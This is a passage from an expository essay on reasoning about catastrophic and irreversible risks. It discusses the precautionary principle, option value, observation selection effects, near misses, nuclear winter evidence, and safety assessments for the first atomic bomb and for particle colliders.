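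Philosophers have looked for a version of the rule that avoids infinities but still puts catastrophe first. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) proposed that people compare options by the risk of catastrophe first, and consider ordinary goods only to break a tie. This rule does rank a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe as better than a one-in-two chance. But almost everything people do might slightly alter the risk of catastrophe, so there may never be a tie to break. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that such a rule is liable to end in paralysis, and that one way of escaping paralysis lets people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. His earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), showed how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off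 between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Novella disagrees with Taleb and colleagues more about the probability of the loss than about its size. He agrees that people should tolerate essentially no risk of human extinction, except in contrived cases. But he thinks harm from modified crops would probably be local and limited, since ecosystems badly damaged by invasive species often settle into a new balance. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016) reprinted a blunter objection from the journalist Ronald Bailey, that Taleb and colleagues simply assume the crops could bring total ruin and then predict it.

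Taleb and colleagues had already answered this kind of complaint in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle* (2014). They say they do not need evidence of harm because what matters is whether harm could spread through a connected system. This is a reasonable way to decide which dangers deserve attention, but the connections only determine how far harm would spread once it had started. If the chance of it starting were low enough, the crops would be a better bet than Novella's fusion experiment.

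Novella also points out that giving up modified crops would mean feeding seven billion people some other way, which has its own risks. When every option is risky, accepting a risk of ruin can improve the overall chance of survival. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin every year, and a new technology would halve that chance but carries a one-off 1 per cent risk of causing ruin itself. The chance of surviving the next century is about 82 per cent without the technology and 90 per cent with it.

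Taleb and colleagues distrust such trade-offs. They expect interventions to have unforeseen effects as dangerous as the original threat, and would rather remove the cause of the threat. They may often be right about these effects, but that claim needs evidence from past interventions because it does not follow from the mathematics of ruin.

### The value of waiting

Economists had worked out a milder argument for caution forty years earlier. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that people who will know more later have an extra reason to delay an irreversible act, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests, but could still be built the next year if planners waited. Economists call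 the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose an act has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is not, it causes an irreversible loss of L. People can act now, never act, or wait one period while they find out whether the act is safe.

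- Acting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × L, or 1.8 − 0.1L.
- Never acting is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, because people then act only if the act is safe, and enjoy the benefit for one period instead of two.

Acting now is better than never acting if L is below 18, but it is better than waiting only if L is below 9. If L is 12, acting now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.9, so someone who compared acting now only with never acting would mistakenly go ahead.

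Irreversibility matters because it makes the loss L larger. Suppose people could stop an unsafe act after the first period and suffer only half the loss. Acting now would then be worth 1.8 − 0.05L, which is better than waiting whenever L is below 18. People could learn whether the act was safe by trying it, because they could stop when they saw the damage.

All this assumes that waiting reveals whether the act is safe. If people can find out only by performing the act, they know no more in the second period than in the first. Acting then is worth 0.9 − 0.1L, which is 0.9 less than acting at once, because they lose a period of benefits. They should therefore act immediately if L is below 18 and never if it is above 18. Option value favours delay only if people can get the information from something other than the act itself, such as a theory, a safe test or a smaller accident elsewhere.

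Waiting may also fail to bring an answer. If L is 12 and people learn nothing by waiting, they should not act in the second period, because acting then would be worth −0.3. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 multiplied by the chance of getting an answer, and it beats acting now only if that chance is above two thirds. If L is above 18, acting now is worse than doing nothing, so waiting is worthwhile if there is any chance of an answer. If there is no chance, waiting is in effect a choice never to act.

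The case for delay has other limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up consumption in one period for more in another. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Someone who dies of a disease while doctors study a possible cure loses as much as someone killed by the cure. The example above leaves out any such harm from delay.

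### The price of failure and its probability

The figures of 18 and 9 assume a 10 per cent chance that the act is unsafe. If that chance is p, acting now beats never acting when L is below 2(1 − p)/p, and beats waiting when L is below (1 − p)/p. If p is one in a million, the thresholds rise to about two million and one million.

Irreversibility raises L, the loss from failure, but not p, the probability of failure. The size of L depends on what people value, and anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction will consider it very large. But as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out, a terminal failure need not worry us if it is improbable enough.

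Two people might agree that a certain act could cause extinction, that extinction is permanent, and that it would be a billion times as bad as one period's benefit is good. The first puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. If one period's benefit counts as 1, she expects to lose 1,000 for a gain of 2, so she refuses. The second puts the chance at one in a trillion, expects to lose only 0.001, and sees no reason even to wait. To find out which of them is right, they would need to learn how dangerous the act is without causing extinction.

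## What can be learned without suffering the catastrophe

Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years without dying out. They have come close to nuclear war and avoided it, and they have watched explosions and fires much smaller than those of a nuclear war. If people can learn from such experience how dangerous a catastrophe would be and how to prevent it, they do not need to suffer one first, and step 6 of the argument is false.

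### The record of survival

A long history of survival is weaker evidence that fatal disasters are rare than it seems, because people will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the evidence.

Imagine 2,000 planets, each with an early human population. Over a million years, half of the planets have a gigantic volcanic eruption, and nine in ten of these eruptions kill everyone. People survive on 100 of the planets with an eruption and on all 1,000 without one. Geologists eventually appear on these 1,100 planets and find traces of an eruption on only 100. If they pooled their records and took the result at face value, they would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, when it was 1 in 2.

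Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom give these figures in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and call the ratio between the two chances, here 5.5, the "overconfidence parameter". If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humans survive it, the parameter equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that history can give us no confidence in estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

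Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" in their title for the part of a planet's possible history that its inhabitants could never discover, because it would have prevented them from existing. For example, no one could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that had struck the Earth within the last million years. When they plotted known craters by age and size, they found almost no large recent ones, which they regard as a possible illustration of the effect. But the plot might look much the same if giant impacts were just rare, since one would be unlikely in a few million years.

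"Anthropic Shadow" argues that the Earth's record can understate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented humans from existing to study it. According to the paper, this bias affects some hazards more than others. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and the bias does not apply to asteroids that have not hit us yet. It is worst for hazards that people know mainly from traces on the Earth.

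Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors should make no correction to their record. He accepts that if the chance of an eruption in any given period is 1 in 2, survivors will typically find eruptions in about 1 period out of 11. But survivors face a different problem, because they don't know the chance and want to estimate it from what they find.

A larger example shows why the answers differ. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 in every period, and a million calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, nine in ten eruptions kill everyone. After eleven periods, the numbers are roughly these:

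| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

A geologist finds traces of exactly one eruption in eleven periods. About 39 per cent of the surviving dangerous planets have this record, but only 10 per cent of the surviving calm ones, so the record on its own favours the dangerous kind by about four to one. However, a calm planet was about 280 times as likely to have survivors. Given both facts, the geologist should think the planet about 72 times as likely to be calm as dangerous, and on a calm planet the chance of an eruption equals the frequency in the record. Thomas shows that, in general, survivors with a long enough record should be confident that the true chance is close to the frequency they observe.

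The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns almost nothing from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he instead picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The geologists who pool their records are like the researcher who seeks out centenarians, unless they also know how many planets died.

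To decide which study a single planet resembles, Thomas imagines a woman, Jill, who lives on Mars, safe from the Earth's volcanoes. She could have watched everyone on Earth die, so the Earth's survival is clearly evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and has the same records. The only extra thing he knows that might matter is that he is Jack, and this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

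Some philosophers would resist this reply because they think that someone reasoning about chances should also consider how many people would exist if each hypothesis were true. Thomas expects controversy here and answers that, in normal situations, people should match their beliefs to the known chances without first working out what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. An online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the correction, though its author is "extremely uncertain" about this.

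Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the age of humanity to estimate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. They assume a constant yearly rate μ, which makes the chance of lasting at least *t* years e^(−μt). Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so they consider any higher rate almost impossible.

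They also apply a less strict test, which rejects rates that would have given humans less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting so long. This lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the limit is 1 in 870,000. These limits cover all natural causes of extinction combined, including unknown ones that a list of known hazards would leave out.

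Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether observation selection could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop the language, writing and science required to measure their own record of survival. But if the risk had been very high, the few populations that survived to produce scientists would mostly have produced them early, and those scientists would have found a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk. If science depends on a single chance step, correcting for observation selection changes the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two.

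The record would be useless only if humans needed almost exactly 200,000 years to become scientists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, so the timing does not seem to have been fixed. Thomas thinks no correction is necessary even if the timing was fixed, because surviving long enough to produce scientists is evidence that the risk was low.

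Extinction rates in other species provide a check that depends less on our own luck. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species, which is well below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or decreased since prehistory. The record for nuclear war is much shorter. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, at which the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only about 1 in 3,000. But the chance would have been 46 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent a year and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record favours the lower of these two risks by only two to one.

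A long record in which nothing has gone wrong can show that a danger is small, but it contains no failures that people could study to find and correct faults.

### Near misses

A near miss can reveal a fault. On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a test had got into the live warning system. NORAD then built a separate site so that staff would no longer run tests on the live computers.

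This was trial and error working as it is supposed to, since people survived the error, explained it and tried again. But the new site guarded against only one kind of fault. In June 1980, a failing computer chip produced more false alarms, and engineers had to add checks for corrupted messages.

The 1979 alarm also left the last steps towards war untested. Officers doubted the screens because the satellites and radars showed no attack. Nobody learned what the president would have done if the satellites and radars had seemed to confirm one. A near miss provides information about the precautions that failed and the one that finally worked, but much less about those that nobody had to use.

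People can also learn from near misses how often war almost happens. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would, by Kennedy's odds, have been more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes. But Kennedy's figure was only his impression, and no one can check it.

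A near miss shows that dangerous situations arise, but also that at least one of them ended without disaster. The model of Ćirković and colleagues can take both facts into account. Suppose people start with no idea how often close calls happen or how often they end in disaster, and treat every possible value of each chance as equally likely. If they then survive *N* years with *k* close calls, the estimated chance of a close call in any year is (k + 1)/(N + 2), and the estimated chance that a close call ends in disaster is 1/(k + 2).

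After 78 years without a close call, multiplying these two figures gives an annual risk of disaster of 0.63 per cent. The result rises to 0.83 per cent with one close call in the same period and 1.04 per cent with four. Each harmless close call makes people more confident of surviving the next, but it raises the estimated total risk because it also leads them to expect more close calls. These numbers depend on an arbitrary starting point. Someone who already knew how often close calls happened would have reason to find another harmless one reassuring.

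Psychological experiments suggest that people often notice only the good outcome of a near miss. In 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported that people judged the manager of a space mission saved by luck about as favorably as the manager of a successful mission, and more favorably than the manager of a failed one. People who heard about earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover.

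In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect depended on how people understood the near miss. People took fewer precautions if they thought of it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they thought of it as one that almost happened. The experiments were about hazards such as hurricanes and oil drilling, so they are only indirect evidence about how governments respond to false alarms. NORAD did respond in 1979, perhaps because no one could mistake a false report of a massive attack for a success.

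### Nuclear winter and the smaller fires

Near misses may help people prevent a nuclear war, but they don't help people predict what one would do to the climate. Scientists have had to study smaller explosions and fires to make those predictions.

The United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric bomb tests before a treaty ended these tests in 1963, and nobody detected any resulting cooling of the Earth. In 1983, Sagan and his colleagues had to explain why. They answered that the explosions had been spread over many years and had taken place over desert, coral atolls, tundra and wasteland, where they set no fires. According to their theory, the worst cooling would come from the black smoke of burning cities, which would absorb sunlight high in the air and leave the ground cold and dark.

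Suspicion is reasonable when a theorist explains away an inconvenient result. But Sagan's explanation also committed him to predicting that many large fires burning at once could cool the ground if their smoke rose high enough.

In early 1991, Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells, storage tanks and refineries. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. He later conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared, although the sky over the Persian Gulf had gone dark at noon and temperatures there had dropped.

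The height matters because rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere, usually within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so smoke there can last for years and spread around the world. Over the Gulf region, the stratosphere begins at about 13 kilometres. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June 1991, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. They found no smoke above about 6 kilometres.

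Locally, the smoke behaved much as the theory required. It absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight, and only about 10 per cent got through its thickest parts. The sun heated the smoke enough to make some of it rise a little further. As some other scientists had predicted, the fires were not intense enough to push it through the stable layers of air above them. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain would have removed them within days.

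Hobbs and Radke found that the Kuwaiti oil fires produced less soot than some people had feared, about a twentieth of certain worst-case predictions. Recent calculations of nuclear winter had used a figure of 3 to 10 per cent for the share of burning petroleum that becomes soot. In the combined smoke from the Kuwaiti fires, the share was 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Two fires in pools of oil, which are more like the fires expected in a nuclear war, gave 1.6 and 2.8 per cent. If the comparison is fair, the calculations overestimated the soot from petroleum, which was supposed to supply about a third of the total.

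The smoke from Kuwait's oil fires never reached the height at which the theory of nuclear winter predicts worldwide cooling, so the fires did not refute the theory. But they showed that Sagan could misjudge whether a fire would send smoke that high, and his forecast for a nuclear war depended on the same kind of judgement.

Wildfires later showed that smoke can keep rising once it gets high enough, because sunlight heats it, which the Kuwait oil fires had not shown. In 2017, smoke from a fire in British Columbia rose far into the stratosphere this way, as scientists had predicted in the 1980s but had never observed. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress had ordered. But these were forest fires, and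 it is harder to estimate how much soot a burning city would produce or how high the fire would carry it.

The few cities that have burned in war provide only rough evidence of how a city would burn in a future one. The 1943 firestorm in Hamburg sent smoke an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres high. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima also caused a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as Hiroshima's, perhaps because there was less to burn, firebreaks stopped it from spreading, and hills shielded some buildings from the heat. The National Academies warn that these fires may be poor guides to modern ones, since building materials, city layouts and fire safety have all changed.

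The review did no modelling of its own and does not predict how severe the cooling would be. It finds that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the harvests, and is relatively large for the fires, their smoke and how people would respond. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have. The largest war the review proposes for future modelling involves 2,000. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

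### When a safe trial is informative

The smaller events are useful to different degrees because each shares different features with the war that scientists want to understand:

| Event | Large fires | Smoke reached the stratosphere | Burning city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric bomb tests | No | No | No |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Yes | No | No |
| Australia, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hamburg, 1943 | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |

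A safe trial can show whether a larger event would cause extinction only if it shares the feature that would make the larger event so deadly. In a nuclear winter, that feature would be enough soot, high enough in the atmosphere, to darken much of the Earth for years. The bomb tests produced enormous explosions but no such soot, so the lack of cooling afterwards was very weak evidence that a war would be safe. The Australian fires provide much better evidence than the tests about what smoke does in the stratosphere.

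No safe trial can fully reproduce the effects of a hundred burning cities, because putting that much soot into the stratosphere would cause the disaster. When a danger comes from a large amount of something that is harmless in small amounts, scientists can study the parts separately. They can measure how smoke rises in one fire and how much soot another produces, then calculate what would happen if a hundred cities burned together. But the effects may not grow in proportion to the amount of smoke. The National Academies note that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may make little difference to the sunlight reaching the ground.

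People also have to know which feature matters before they can tell whether a trial shares it. De Havilland's engineers did not know that their test cabin was tougher than the ones in service. Sagan's theory explained why the bomb tests were a poor guide, but he was still wrong about Kuwait.

Step 6 is therefore too sweeping for nuclear war. People have corrected faults in warning systems without fighting a nuclear war, and they have learned from forest fires how smoke behaves in the stratosphere. But they still have to rely on calculations to judge whether a war with 2,000 warheads would ruin harvests around the world, and some of the weakest evidence behind those calculations is about how modern cities burn.

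## Single-run risks with no opponent: the first atomic bomb, colliders and mirror bacteria

Scientists who study nuclear winter can look at smaller fires, but the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to decide whether it might burn up the whole atmosphere before anyone had exploded one of any size. Later physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders, and biologists now face one about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Nobody was trying to defeat the scientists' precautions in any of these cases, although mirror bacteria would evolve.

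### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse nearby, the reaction might spread around the world. The same worry applied to hydrogen in the sea.

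Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought they needed more experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who would head the theorists at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and told the journalist John Horgan that he had found ignition "just incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

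The best-known version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. But Bethe said the matter was already clear before the test.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each patch of hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when fast electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and the fire goes out if this ratio is above 1.

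Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought the reaction could usefully supply. Even so, the lowest safety factor was about 1.6, reached only at temperatures above a hundred billion degrees.

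The bomb had no chance of heating enough air to that temperature, so everyone's safety did not depend on the small factor of 1.6 alone. Fusing nitrogen releases helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy before the reaction could sustain itself. Heating a ball of air with a radius of 57 metres to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and the Trinity bomb fissioned only about one kilogram.

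The report still ended with doubts. Konopinski and his co-authors mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also thought that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

Bethe (1946) offered evidence from stars in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, whose centres he put at about 20 million degrees, compared with about one million in the air around a bomb. If these elements reacted quickly at such temperatures, they would already have done so in the stars. Instead, even one of the likelier reactions, between two hydrogen nuclei, would take billions of years to use up a star's hydrogen. Bethe admitted that the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical, so he treated this evidence only as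 support for the calculations.

Physicists could also have tested the weakest assumption safely. A laboratory accelerator can collide a few nitrogen nuclei without endangering the atmosphere, and the results carry over very well, because two nuclei that meet at a given speed are just as likely to fuse there as in a fireball. If fusion had turned out to be far easier than Konopinski and his co-authors assumed, the safety factor would have been wrong. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge made these measurements in the 1950s, several years after the first explosion, without being told why anyone wanted them. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed.

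Measurements could not rule out a process that nobody had thought of. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the 1954 test at Bikini. The bomb's designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a contribution from lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. An error of that size could have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to a bomb that was too small by a factor of a million.

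### The "three in a million" story

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a magazine, the *American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown the chance of vaporising the Earth to be more than about three in one million. According to Buck, the figure came out slightly lower, and the project went on. (Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.)

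Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and LA-602 contains no probability. But Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

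Compton died in 1962, so his silence lasted only about three years and proves little. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither his calculations nor Konopinski's, which would explain why Compton remained worried after the others had stopped. Bethe himself had not always put it so strongly. According to *Time*, he told a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew.

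Three in a million is a strange limit, whatever Compton said. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss from a risk of that size was about 7,000 lives. Many people might have accepted that in a war that was killing tens of millions. The expected loss rises to 1.5 billion lives if Sagan's 500 trillion future people are included.

The harmless result at Trinity is almost no evidence about who was right, because the physicists were certain to survive if ignition was impossible and almost certain to survive if the chance was three in a million. Physicists made the calculation, judged whether it was good enough and carried out the test, so anyone outside the project who might have set a different standard had no say.

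### Strangelets and cosmic rays

By the end of the century the public was asking similar questions about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York State, would produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

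Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for a collider to cause a catastrophe through strange matter. Strange matter would have to be stable, and so would negatively charged lumps of it. The collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to survive slowing down in ordinary matter and then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

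They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same argument in 1983 against a different fear, that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything in its path.

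When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces flies off at great speed and might break up before doing any damage. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and may leave a strangelet almost at rest, where it has a better chance to grow. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and some would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so Dar and his colleagues concluded that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years.

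Using the Moon and the stars as evidence also raises the problem of observation selection, since nobody would be left to report the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

### Kent on acceptable risk

Without claiming that RHIC was dangerous, Kent asked whether the limits drawn from the Moon and stars would be enough without the theoretical arguments, as both groups of reviewers had first suggested. He multiplied each limit by the roughly six billion people then alive. A chance of 2 in 100 million means an average of 120 deaths, and he thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

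The official review for Brookhaven, by Wit Busza and three colleagues, had made a worse mistake. In the first version, they wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error", although that limit allows an average of 600,000 deaths. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and refined their most cautious limit to one in 100,000, which allows an average of 60,000 deaths. They also stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without any such limit.

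Dar and his colleagues had meanwhile written that their limit on the yearly risk made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this limit allowed a high probability of disaster over such a period. If the yearly risk were as high as the limit, the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63 per cent.

Kent looked for a better standard in British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people to one in a million a year. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so the same standard would limit that risk to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the count includes people who would have lived during the billion years humanity might still have on Earth, Kent roughly estimates that 10¹⁷ lives would be lost, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

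These numbers are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk could be zero, and Kent says it is zero if current theory is right. He complains that nobody had decided beforehand how low the limit must be. Responding to the objection that he ignored the benefits of research, he allowed that a discovery at RHIC might conceivably save many lives. But anyone who argues that way is claiming that the benefits justify the risk, while the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

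According to Kent, the US government relied partly on the first version of the Busza review when it authorised RHIC, and he knew of no attempt to seek new authorisation after the review was revised. He wanted society to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable, and he wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help judge its safety.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues raised a difficulty that applies even if everyone agrees on the limit. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to allow for the chance that it is not:

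P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

*X* is the disaster, and *A* means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. P(X | not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument has a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the chance of disaster is still only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

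The first row of this table is that example, and the others show what happens when one figure changes:

| Risk according to the report | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

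The second row is relevant to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for this. But Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of the danger, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Lowering a report's figure from one in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰ barely changes the total risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a mistake in the report.

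Serious mistakes in scientific papers are more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more careful, but the argument about exploding stars had some thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed.

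The formula also shows how someone could arrive at a number like Compton's, though there is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way. Suppose the calculations showed that ignition was impossible but had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that if they were wrong, ignition had a three in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of ignition would be three in a million. Bethe could still be right that physics left nothing to chance, because the probability would measure how far people should trust the physicists.

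Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, assuming that society would tolerate an average loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a good argument, and said that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

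But they had no argument for a higher figure, and admitted that nobody really knows what it should be. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger. Even if the case against strangelets had been flawed, all five of Kent's conditions would still have to be true before a strangelet could destroy anything. Correcting the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found, for example, left the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the limit from exploding stars. The formula is a good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but it cannot by itself show that an experiment is too dangerous.

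One way to reduce the chance of error is to use several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Steven Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes in 2008. They argued first that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge. Black holes made by cosmic rays would then be charged too, so the Earth would have stopped them long ago, and its survival would show that they were harmless. If both these arguments failed, a black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

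If the three arguments were independent and each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. But some of the same physics supports more than one of them, so the real chance is probably higher. Kent had noted the same weakness in the case for RHIC, where the limits from the Moon and stars also depended on theory.

CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, went ahead. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence about risks as small as one in a million.

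### Mirror bacteria

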